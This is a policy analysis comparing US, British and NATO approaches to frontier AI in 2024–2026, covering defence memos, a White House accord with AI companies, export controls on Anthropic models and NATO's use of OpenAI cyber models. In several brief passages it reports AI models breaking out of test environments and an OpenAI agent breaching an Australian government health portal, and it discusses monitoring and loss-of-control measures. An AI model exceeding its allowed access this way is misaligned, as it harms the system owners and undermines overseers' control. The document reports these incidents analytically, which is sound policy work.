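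The agencies largely agree. In November Horne said Britain could face an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but not "because AI has invented new ways to attack us". He blamed organisations that had spent decades "doing tech on the cheap", and argued that attackers could now discover and exploit old weaknesses on a once unimaginable scale. Haigh acknowledged that only the urgency of his advice was new.

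This reply is good but limited. The 88% figure covers how attackers got in, not whether AI helped them, and two of the four routes involve exploiting exposed software, which the models in AISI's tests are good at. An organisation could once hope that nobody would look for its weaknesses. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in October 2025 that there was a kind of "beauty" in not knowing the true extent of the problem, and that AI was about to end that ignorance. He expected a painful correction for firms that could not use AI to defend themselves, but thought the country would end up better off.

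The Zero Energy results count against the view that good basic security is enough, because AISI built the range to follow many of the recommended practices and the models still got through. But the agencies also recommend monitoring and a quick response, which the range did not have, and the NCSC thinks a security team could probably have detected these attacks. That is plausible, but AISI has not yet tested it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to give the next version of the range stronger separation between parts of the network and a choice of starting points inside and outside it. He does not list a team of human defenders among the changes.

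## How American and allied documents differ

Two American agencies signed the Five Eyes warning of June 2026, which shows that the United States and its allies can agree publicly that frontier AI is dangerous. They agree less about what governments should do, and the American position has changed considerably since 2024.

### From "responsible speed" to "speed wins"

American fear of losing an AI race predates Donald Trump's second term. President Biden signed the first American national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, three months after NATO revised its own strategy. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), the memorandum's premise was that advances at the frontier of AI would soon have significant implications for national security. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned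 that without "responsible speed" the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, Castro (2024) took this to mean that Biden's team was seriously worried about losing a global AI race.

Biden's memorandum was unusual for its tests, which came with deadlines:

- The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute had 180 days to seek early access to at least two frontier models and test them before release. It would check whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the building of other models that could do these things.
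- The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of models' use in cyberattacks.
- The Energy Department had 180 days to complete a first evaluation of what a frontier model knew about nuclear and radiological weapons.

In late 2024 American policy was more specific about catastrophic risk than NATO's. Companies could refuse the Commerce Department's tests, but NATO's strategy had called safety concerns about such models significant without asking for any tests. The item on models that build other models comes close to the self-improvement that the head of MI6 called imminent two years later. Biden's officials added that harm could occur "even without malicious intent", which covers hazards from the AI system itself.

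The Trump administration changed the order of priorities. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) put removing obstacles to American companies first, though it still gave the government a part in testing frontier models for cyber and weapons risks. Three of Trump's advisers wrote in the plan, "The AI race is America's to win", and Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

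The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the defence department, went further in January 2026. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to become an "AI-first" force and told them that "speed wins". He wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He listed testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers" to fast adoption, and set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

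Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Few defence documents mention alignment, and here Hegseth accepts that a misaligned model is a risk, though a smaller one than delay. He didn't define "imperfect" or give evidence for this ranking. The ranking is easy to defend for a chatbot that sometimes ignores formatting instructions, but much harder to defend for the planned Agent Network, which is meant to support decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

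### The accord with six companies

By summer the White House was paying more attention to the models themselves. An executive order of 2 June 2026 encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). If everyone complied, the government could examine a model for a month before its release, and the Pentagon would install it within a month afterwards.

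The details of that American review are secret, so outsiders can't argue with it as they can with the test results that Britain's AISI publishes. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish the voluntary framework behind the review.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The companies also promised to ensure that their models "do not hack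 or access technical systems in unintended ways". Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments.

That promise is the closest Trump's White House has come to a policy on loss of control. It doesn't formally contradict Hegseth's memo, because the accord applies to companies that build models and the memo to forces that use them. But the Pentagon wants those models within weeks, so it has an interest in how carefully the companies do the work.

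The accord is voluntary. It doesn't name a common auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company could choose a lenient auditor or method. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. But the signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

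### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain wants governments to agree on shared rules for AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations in September 2026 that he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for safe AI development (NDTV, *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*, 2026). He gave more detail to a committee of MPs on 30 November, the day after he received a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026). In it, AISI wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems.

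10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the four guardrails that Burnham wants in his "Manchester compact". People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

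Both the compact and the accord provide for outside checks on developers, but they differ mainly in who learns the results. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the company's own board, whereas Burnham wants governments and the public to hear about the risks too. If a model escaped from a test and the company quietly fixed the problem, that might satisfy the accord but would break the compact's reporting rule.

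However, the compact, unlike the accord, doesn't exist. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report of an analysis by Politico, describes a British government caught between an American administration that resists international regulation and AI laboratories whose warnings are getting darker. Burnham would need both Washington and Beijing to agree. His officials are considering something like a "coalition of the willing", and he will probably avoid any big move when he takes over the presidency from Trump in Miami in December.

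Britain has also put this plan ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain, like the US federal government, therefore currently has no binding law on frontier models. Its reasons are also economic. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Office minister said Britain wants to address the most critical risks "to drive adoption and enable growth".

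### Adversaries and the race

American officials worry most about China. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the plan's aim as supremacy in the race with China. In their March 2025 threat assessment, the American intelligence agencies judged that China had a strategy to replace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. In September 2026 the NSA (2026) and two other agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. Hegseth's memo is an exception because its public text refers to a race and to adversaries but names no country, though the memo also has a classified annex.

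European governments think first of Russia, which few people consider a leader in AI. In the Los Angeles Times article *Wary of Washington, Europe frets it will be left behind*, Max Bergmann of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, contrasted an America intent on winning the AI race with Europeans who think "we just need to deter Russia". Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, told the newspaper that Russia lagged far behind in talent and data centres but could work with China.

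The difference in adversaries doesn't divide the United States from all its allies, because Japan, Canada and Denmark worry about China too.

Nearly everyone uses the language of a race, but they see their own positions in it differently. Hegseth told his forces to "build on" their lead, while the British defence ministry feared that Britain would "increasingly fall behind" and Canada's generals feared losing their "relevance". The instructions can still be almost identical. Hegseth wanted frontier models for his staff "at all classification levels", and five months later British defence leaders promised them "across all classifications".

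### General AI under a new name

Since September 2026, searching American documents for "superintelligence" has been a poor way to learn what officials think about AI that far surpasses people, which is what researchers normally mean by the word. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, so it covers even a program that sorts spare parts. A presidential adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition, which only Congress can enact.

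*Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI office took its new name on 13 November and kept the same programmes. Hegseth's January memo, written before the renaming, doesn't mention AGI, and neither does the British ministry's letter from that June. The 2025 British defence review and AISI's letter to Burnham use more modest terms than "super intelligence", but they make checkable claims about the future. The review includes a sentence on when AGI might arrive, and the letter addresses whether AI could build more capable AI without people.

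### Suppliers and "sovereignty"

Hegseth worried that American companies might restrict how his forces used their models. He ordered that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use" and told the department to use models without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. He also wanted systems built from parts that the department could replace quickly, so that it could more easily drop a difficult supplier.

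The allies worry about the American government. They can't write an "any lawful use" clause that binds it, and the export restrictions of June 2026 did not reassure them.

Both sides call their preferred policy "sovereignty", but they mean different things by it. At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation promoted "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Dallas Express' *U.S. Reveals Tech Corps, Financing, And Standards To Power Global AI Adoption* (2026) explains that this meant countries would use the leading technology while keeping control of their data. An ally could become sovereign in this sense by buying American technology. Canada's AI minister, by contrast, meant buying less from America when he called sovereignty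 "a form of safety".

### What governments signed

Whether a government signed a text is stronger evidence of its position than the phrases it uses. None of the texts in the table is legally binding, so endorsing them would have committed a government to little, and a refusal was probably deliberate.

| Text | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
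| Blueprint for action on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, Paris, February 2025 | Declined | Declined | Signed |
| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Declined | Endorsed | Declined |

About 60 governments and organisations signed the Paris declaration, including France, Germany, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. The declaration is separate from the pledge on autonomous weapons made at the same summit. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, for different reasons. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The British government complained that the text was not practical enough about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. Many researchers who worry about catastrophic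 risk also thought the declaration dealt with that risk weakly, so Britain's refusal is poor evidence that it cared less about safety than the signatories did.

The difference is clearer at the military AI summits, where the United States has moved away from its main allies. It endorsed the texts of the first two summits under Biden but declined to endorse the third, from A Coruña, under Trump. Britain, France, Germany, Canada and South Korea all endorsed it. Support for common principles has also shrunk more widely. About 60 countries endorsed the Seoul blueprint, but only 35 of the 85 present at A Coruña endorsed that summit's text.

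### Disagreement on each side

American agencies don't all share Hegseth's priorities. The NSA and CISA signed the Five Eyes warning, and the June order had them and others working on cyber defence. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance still prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. These positions can coexist because nearly all the warnings concern hackers and weapons, and faster adoption can seem like part of the defence against both.

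On 4 October 2026 Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. Nine days later Britain's MI5 announced its AI Threat Assessment Centre. Trump wanted the force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (RadarOnline, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*, 2026), whereas MI5's centre is supposed to work out which AI dangers are real.

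Britain is just as divided. Notizie.it's *G20 2027* reported that the government's AI and autonomy partnership with the United States joins the defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with the Pentagon's AI office. The government disclosed the partnership alongside Burnham's plan for global standards. The British office charged with speeding up military AI is therefore working with the office that Hegseth told to act as if it were at war, while Downing Street campaigns for human control. NATO's leaders had also prioritised speed at Ankara that summer.

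### Why they differ

There are four main explanations, and the best way to test them is to ask what changed when American policy did.

The first explanation is that the countries face different threats. It fits Europe well, because a government that fears Russia has no rival at the frontier of AI and is freer to talk about rules. But it does not explain why Japan and Australia, which worry about China, also signed the Paris declaration, or why Biden ordered his safety tests when China was already America's main competitor.

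Another explanation is that most of the leading AI companies are American. Rules on frontier models would fall mostly on them, and an American president can get their leaders to sign an accord in one afternoon. Britain can't compete with America or China in computing power or number of developers, so it has tried to put itself at the centre of the debate on oversight, as The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) observes. One of Politico's sources said a compact would be a huge victory for the middle powers. These different positions probably explain why Britain proposes global rules while America prefers promises from companies. They don't explain the change in Washington, because most of the leading companies were already American in 2024. Nor do they explain why China, which also has strong AI companies, signed in Paris.

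Legal tradition explains only part of the difference between American and allied documents. The European Union has a binding AI Act, while the United States relies on voluntary commitments, but the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Britain has no such law, and testing under the Biden administration was also voluntary.

The change of president best explains the shift in tone and in what Washington would sign. Between October 2024 and February 2025, American policy on international AI agreements changed with the president, while the adversary, the companies and the legal system stayed much the same. This explanation is incomplete, because Trump himself moved between January and September 2026, from a memo that put speed above alignment to an accord that asks companies to monitor alignment. Events seem to have contributed to his move, above all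 the disclosures that companies' own models had broken out of tests.

The Manchester summit in November 2027 won't separate the president's influence from the companies', because Trump will still be in office and most of the leading companies will probably still be American. The next change of administration, in January 2029, would be a better test.

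## What allies did about access to American models in 2026

The differences between Washington and its allies had practical consequences in 2026 because most leading models come from American companies and the American government can restrict who uses them. The allies' responses are good evidence of what they wanted.

### Who got Claude Mythos first

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*, published by The Next Web and citing Politico, reports that the NSA and CISA tested Mythos for both digital espionage and defence. In one government test, the model found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours. It can do the same to other countries' networks, so the allies had good reason to want it and Washington to be careful with it.

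Britain was one of the few countries that could evaluate Mythos at the start, and its AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in attacks on simulated networks that month. Having trained testers probably helped Britain get access, because it could offer results in return. Germany asked for access from the launch, as Adevărul's *Inteligența artificială ar putea fi folosită de Donald Trump ca armă* reports in Romanian, and EU institutions openly demanded it. Anthropic later widened Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos with outside organisations. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the planned expansion covered 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

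The requests show that European governments thought the model mattered for security, but not whether they were more afraid of attackers with similar tools or of being the last ally to get it.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive on two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, it switched both models off for all customers. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive had not required a general shutdown. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

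The government's letter cited national security but gave no specifics. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had raised concerns about possible jailbreaks (ways to make a model ignore its safeguards) and about the models reaching the wrong hands. Banning foreigners is a reasonable way to keep the models out of the wrong hands, but it does little about jailbreaks, which work just as well for American criminals.

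As Anthropic described it, the order made no exception for allies, so a British official who wanted to test Mythos 5 faced the same restriction as an engineer in Beijing. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so organisations that already had the older Mythos Preview may have been able to keep using it.

The Five Eyes cyber agencies issued their joint warning on 22 June, ten days into the shutdown. The officials addressed it to company executives and wrote about attackers, so Adevărul and The Next Web are probably wrong to present it as partly a result of the dispute over access. But the timing was awkward for four of the five countries, because their agencies were telling companies to use AI in their own defence while an American order kept two of the most capable models from those companies.

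### Why Washington lifted the restriction

Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, signed the letter that imposed the controls. Within about a week he led meetings alongside the G7 summit in France on widening access to advanced models, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. On 26 June the government told Anthropic that it could restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations, according to *Fable’s return and fallout*. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that exporting either model no longer required a licence, ending a restriction that had lasted 18 days.

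Adevărul reports that the reversal came after the G7 talks, which suggests that allied pressure worked. But in his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited "significant progress" in negotiations with Anthropic, which had committed to working with the government on standards for assessing the models' security. His account is first-hand, though he would have had little reason to say so if foreign leaders had changed his mind. The talks with allies may have sped up a decision that depended mainly on Anthropic, but no public evidence proves that they did.

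Even after the reversal, the allies could lose access again. Axios reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Adevărul describes those partners as a small group of approved American companies, so European governments regained access to Anthropic's models but had to wait for GPT-5.6.

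Allies could also lose a supplier over a dispute they weren't part of. Earlier in the year, Anthropic and the Pentagon had broken off negotiations over the use of AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The American government then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to Techzine's *After Pentagon deal, OpenAI sets its sights on NATO*. There is no public evidence that this dispute led to the June order, but a European agency that had built its defences around Claude would have had reason to worry about both.

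### The dispute around the Ankara summit

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's work on cyber policy, predicted that allies would discuss access on the sidelines because they avoid formal talks on subjects that lack consensus. Access is almost impossible to raise formally because NATO decides by consensus, so the United States would have to agree to any text that criticised it.

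The American delegation sent mixed signals. The State Department's cyber bureau, which was being reorganised, did not plan to send anyone. A department spokesperson said every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities", but did not explain who decides which capabilities are trusted. Jeanne Shaheen, a Democratic senator, went partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access to models.

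Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that every capability AI gives to adversaries is also available to allies, if they are ready to act first. That is true of models that anyone can buy or download, but it had not been true of Mythos 5 for most of June.

The allies don't appear to have jointly and publicly demanded guaranteed access, but some made their own arrangements. According to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), Germany and the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure technology supply chains, in the same month as the shutdown. Britain's defence ministry promised its staff that it would work with Washington on access.

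### NATO's arrangement with OpenAI

OpenAI began seeking a NATO contract in March, soon after it replaced Anthropic as a supplier to the Pentagon. On 17 November, during the NATO Edge conference in Izmir, it announced that NATO's central bodies were using its cybersecurity models through NCIA, the agency that runs the alliance's networks. Access comes through Daybreak, a programme for vetted defenders, who can use the models to review software, investigate suspicious activity, confirm suspected flaws, and develop and test fixes.

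OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* gives one figure for the scale of this work: NATO had used up to 300 billion "raw input and output tokens" a month. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads (input) and writes (output), and in English prose a token averages about three-quarters of a word. If a line of computer code takes about ten tokens, 300 billion tokens would be enough to read a million-line program 30,000 times.

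The company's figure may overstate how much software NATO examined, because an AI agent rereads much of the same material at every step of a task and a raw count presumably includes each rereading. "Up to" also makes the figure a maximum, not an average. Two weeks later, at an Amazon Web Services (AWS) conference in Las Vegas, the head of NCIA, Dylan Browne, said his agency was processing over 10 billion tokens a day with one provider, according to Computertrends' *NATO hledá rychlejší cestu od cloudu k rozhodování*, a Czech report. That is about 300 billion a month, which is similar to the company's figure and makes it credible.

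It is still a measure of effort. NATO doesn't appear to have published how many flaws the models found in its systems, how serious they were or how many false alarms its staff had to check. Browne may not know all of this himself. According to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, he told the same conference that NCIA doesn't know how many people use some of its applications or what they do with them. The agency plans to start work within six months on ways to measure this.

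Browne called the models "a generational leap in cyber security" in OpenAI's announcement, according to Yeni Şafak. He also said that learning more about token use and costs would help NATO "evaluate competing solutions", which suggests it had not yet settled on a supplier. In Las Vegas he wanted to add a second model so that his staff could compare results and find what the first had missed.

NATO's current rules let it use commercial clouds for information classed as Restricted, but not for Secret information. Browne said about 80% of NATO's administrative and operational work takes place at the Restricted level. The agency runs smaller models on its own premises for intelligence and logistics. It also hopes AI will help with a staff shortage, since it employs only about 4,500 people and has 300 vacant technical posts.

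### What the European agencies found

Other European bodies have published more about results than NATO has. OpenAI lists ENISA (the EU's cyber agency) and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland among the users of its cyber models. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure.

ENISA used the models to identify four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and developers have published fixes for all four. ENISA also reviewed 27 software projects with CERT-EU, the team that handles cyber incidents for EU institutions, using frontier models from several companies. The software's maintainers assessed 88 potential flaws and confirmed about 84 of them, or 95%. This rate is impressive because false alarms are a common problem with automated searches, but it covers only the findings that maintainers assessed and does not measure how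 many flaws the models missed. The review tested source code, not live applications, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026).

The Polish case is the most persuasive. CERT Polska, the national cyber incident response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real devices. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed.

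All these agencies would want a model that can find a flaw in a router before an attacker does, even if they thought AI would never get any better. NATO's token count is therefore no evidence of whether its officials expect AGI. Better evidence would be spending that made sense only if AGI were likely, such as paying a team to plan for the sudden replacement of most staff work. The June order is equally limited as evidence of American beliefs about AGI, because a government that fears what a model can do to computer networks has enough reason to restrict it.

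### Less time, and Article 5

NATO's senior cyber official, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, has explained the alliance's interest mostly by pointing to how little time defenders may have. In May he said new tools could cut the time between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it from perhaps weeks to a few hours, according to Digi24's *NATO avertizează că IA reduce drastic termenele de reacție*. Defenders might then have only minutes to fix it. On 3 December he said the gap had sometimes been years and could now shrink to "hours, even minutes", The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reported.

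Both statements are about what could happen. The trend he described matches what the cyber agencies have published, but he gave no case in which an attacker had needed only minutes. His comparison is also loose, since its starting point changed from weeks to years.

He also said that a large cyberattack could in some circumstances justify invoking Article 5, the clause of NATO's treaty under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. NATO has taken this position since 2014. The exact wording of his remark is uncertain because the source, UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China*, is a Ukrainian report that relies on another outlet. AI could make Article 5 harder to apply to cyberattacks if governments have minutes to respond but need days to work out who attacked them.

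Browne said NATO's annual spending on protecting its systems had risen tenfold, to somewhere between tens of millions and nearly hundreds of millions of dollars. He did not give an exact figure or say when the increase began. He was answering a question from Asharq Al-Awsat about how many AI-assisted attacks NATO sees, but he gave no count.

NATO's exercises have adopted AI at different speeds. In early November, participants at Crossed Swords in Tallinn used Daybreak to build and test AI agents for cyber operations under human oversight. A few weeks later, NATO held Cyber Coalition, its largest cyber defence exercise, for 29 members and five partner countries. "At the moment, we don't use AI within the exercise," said Alan Sewell, one of its lead planners. Security and ethical issues had made the planners hesitate. Their caution is understandable, but it meant that some 1,800 people practised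 against slower attackers than those Ellermann-Kingombe described that week.

### When the hazard is an American company's system

Browne told his audience in Las Vegas that human attackers are hard to distinguish from those who use AI agents, and that people are ultimately behind the tools either way. An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal is hard to reconcile with that account. The hazard came from an American company's system, and the United States is Australia's most important ally.

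The usual responses to a hostile intrusion would help little here. Expelling diplomats would be absurd. Article 5 does not cover Australia and was not written for a malfunctioning product. An ally depends on the company's own records to learn what the agent did and why. It can demand those records, stop using the company's models until it is satisfied, or press Washington for binding rules. Any of these would be stronger evidence of concern about loss of control than the Five Eyes warning, where the agencies asked nothing of AI developers.

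NATO's conduct suggests the opposite. In November it announced an arrangement with OpenAI, whose models had already broken into real systems during tests. The public announcement included no new condition about agents that exceed their instructions, though OpenAI said it was fully committed to NATO's principles for responsible AI. NATO may have examined the incidents privately and accepted the company's explanation.

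### Closer partnership or independent capability

The June shutdown gave allies a reason to get closer to Washington and the American companies, so that they keep access the next time it is restricted. It also supported the opposite conclusion, that no ally should rely on models a foreign official can turn off with a letter. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) thought the order would hurt the administration's plan to export American AI, because other countries already wanted more control over the technology.

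Most governments have done some of both, and the sums are hard to compare.

| Who pays | Amount | What it is for | Which route it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 billion | Subsidised Daybreak access, training and support worldwide | Partnership |
| NATO's NCIA | Over $2 billion a year | Technology of every kind, including commercial cloud services and local computing | Mostly partnership |
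| Canada | C$1.6 billion | Investment in Cohere, a Canadian developer of frontier models | Independence |
| Britain | £180 million | A procurement programme whose first two winners are British | Independence in software around the models |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Suppliers rarely pay so much of the cost of becoming indispensable, and allies should ask what the service will cost once the subsidy ends. NCIA's spending has risen by 30%, according to ECO's *Agência digital da NATO subiu despesa com tecnologia em 30%* (2026), but only part of that spending goes on AI. In Europe, two private companies, Helsing of Germany and Mistral of France, also have a defence AI alliance.

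The case for partnership is stronger in the short run. CERT Polska needed to fix routers this year and could not wait for a European model. But dependence becomes more dangerous as use grows. The 18-day shutdown in June was mostly an annoyance to allies who were still asking for access. A similar shutdown would be much worse for an organisation that sends 10 billion tokens a day through one supplier and whose analysts have moved to other work.

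NATO officials seem to have noticed the risk. On 18 November, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Ellermann-Kingombe told a conference in Brussels that the alliance had to be able to withstand disruption to its AI-enabled capabilities, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026). He didn't mention the American government as a possible cause.

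The second model Browne wants would help if one company had an outage or raised its prices. It would not protect NATO from US government restrictions if the second company were also American. Axios warned in June that the controls on Anthropic could grow into a licensing system for other laboratories. Nobody can remotely switch off models that NATO runs on its own computers, but these models are smaller than the best American ones, and Browne complained that both the hardware and the models go out of date quickly.

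## Where general AI and catastrophic risk are missing, and why

NATO's AI strategy is not the only allied document with gaps on AGI and catastrophic risk, though the gaps are not always the same. The table compares documents already described, using these search terms:

- Frontier AI: "frontier", "foundation model", "generative AI" or "language model".
- AGI: "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "general AI" or "superintelligence".
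- Mass-casualty weapons: AI together with "biological", "chemical", "pathogen" or "weapons of mass destruction".
- Loss of control: "loss of control", "human oversight", "alignment" or "rogue", where the subject is an AI system that people can't readily stop.

"Mentioned" means officials referred to the subject, in these words or equivalent ones. "Assessed" means they also judged how it could happen, how likely it is or how serious it would be. A dash means the evidence is inconclusive.

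| Institution and documents | Frontier AI | AGI | AI-enabled mass-casualty weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO members: summary of the 2024 AI strategy | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO): reports of 2023 and 2025 | Mentioned | Mentioned | Assessed | – |
| British Ministry of Defence: 2022 strategy, 2025 review, 2026 letter | Mentioned | Mentioned (2022, 2025) | Mentioned (2022) | Absent (2026) |
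| Heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ: speeches, 2025–2026 | Assessed | Mentioned, in other words | Assessed | Mentioned |
| UK Government Office for Science with AISI: scenarios for 2030 | Assessed | Assessed | – | Assessed |
| Five Eyes cyber agencies: joint statement, 2026 | Assessed | – | Absent | Absent |
| Norwegian Intelligence Service: *Focus 2026* | Mentioned | Absent | Assessed | Absent |
| Danish Defence Intelligence Service: 2025 outlook | – | Absent | Absent | Absent |
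| Canada's defence department: 2024 AI strategy | Mentioned | Mentioned, then excluded | – | Absent |

The table omits Australia, Japan and South Korea because failing to find a policy on AGI is weaker evidence than confirming that a particular document does not use a term.

Loss of control has the most gaps, and only two entries, both British, clearly deal with it. But counting keywords can mislead. In NATO's summary, a search for "general" finds "general-purpose technology" and the UN General Assembly, and a search for "weapon" finds only "the weaponization of gendered narratives". A search for "AGI" would miss MI5 head McCallum's warning about an actor that can out-think people. The marks also don't show emphasis, since one sentence on AGI in a long defence review counts as a mention.

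### Six explanations

Consensus drafting may partly explain NATO's silence on general AI and catastrophic risk, but it doesn't seem to be the whole reason. The alliance's scientists, who don't need governments to approve their wording, mention AGI and warn about AI-assisted biological weapons, while the text that 32 governments cleared does neither. Yet many governments, including China's, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which covers problems of control. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service also mentions neither AGI nor loss of control in its outlook, though it needs no foreign government's consent.

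Defence officials may also be leaving the subject to civilian colleagues. This explanation fits the British Ministry of Defence, whose leaders omitted loss of control from their 2026 letter. The House of Lords Library's account of government work on that risk covers AISI and the Central AI Risk Function, a unit in the technology department, but lists no military body. The explanation doesn't fit MI5, because McCallum discussed the alignment problem publicly even though AISI already had teams working on it.

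Some of the missing material may be secret, and the full text of NATO's 2024 strategy could fill several gaps in the table. A Canadian document offers a rare way to test this explanation. In May 2023 the Privy Council Office's intelligence analysts wrote a two-page inventory of AI risks for official use only, after consulting Five Eyes partners and others. It became public through the Foreign Interference Commission (2024), an official inquiry. The analysts thought that AI could increase the risk of chemical or biological weapons spreading to non-state groups, though it might not overcome every barrier. They also expected "unexpected and unintended leaps in capability" that could lead to strategic surprise. They warned of accidents with unpredictable autonomous systems but did not mention AGI or loss of control. This restricted document therefore had much the same gaps as the public ones,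 but it is a weak test because it was unclassified and written within months of ChatGPT's release.

Long planning cycles are another possible cause. Canada's defence department wrote a strategy in 2024 with a goal for 2030, and set AGI aside. McCallum sees the problem in his own service, and said his job was now to make MI5 develop faster than people usually like, according to El Balad. But long planning cycles would not explain the British letter, which dates from June 2026 and dealt with that year's models. Nor would they explain NATO's web page *Innovation and technology adoption*, which officials updated during the Ankara summit and which still introduces AI alongside drones as a technology "reshaping the way that conflicts are fought". They also would not explain why the ministry's promise to consider existential risks appears in the oldest British document in the table.

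Canada's strategy is the clearest case of scepticism about AGI, which it excludes, citing disagreement among experts. Scepticism doesn't explain the British defence review, which assumes AGI will arrive but gives it only one sentence.

Finally, officials may use other words for the same thing, as McCallum did. That doesn't explain the gaps in NATO's summary, because even read loosely, no passage in it describes a system that escapes its operators' control.

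Slow planning and doubts about AGI therefore help explain the gaps in the AGI column, but they explain much less of the silence on loss of control. In Britain, the best explanation for that silence is the division of labour between ministries. That explanation is weaker for countries where no civilian body has taken on the issue.

### What outside researchers found

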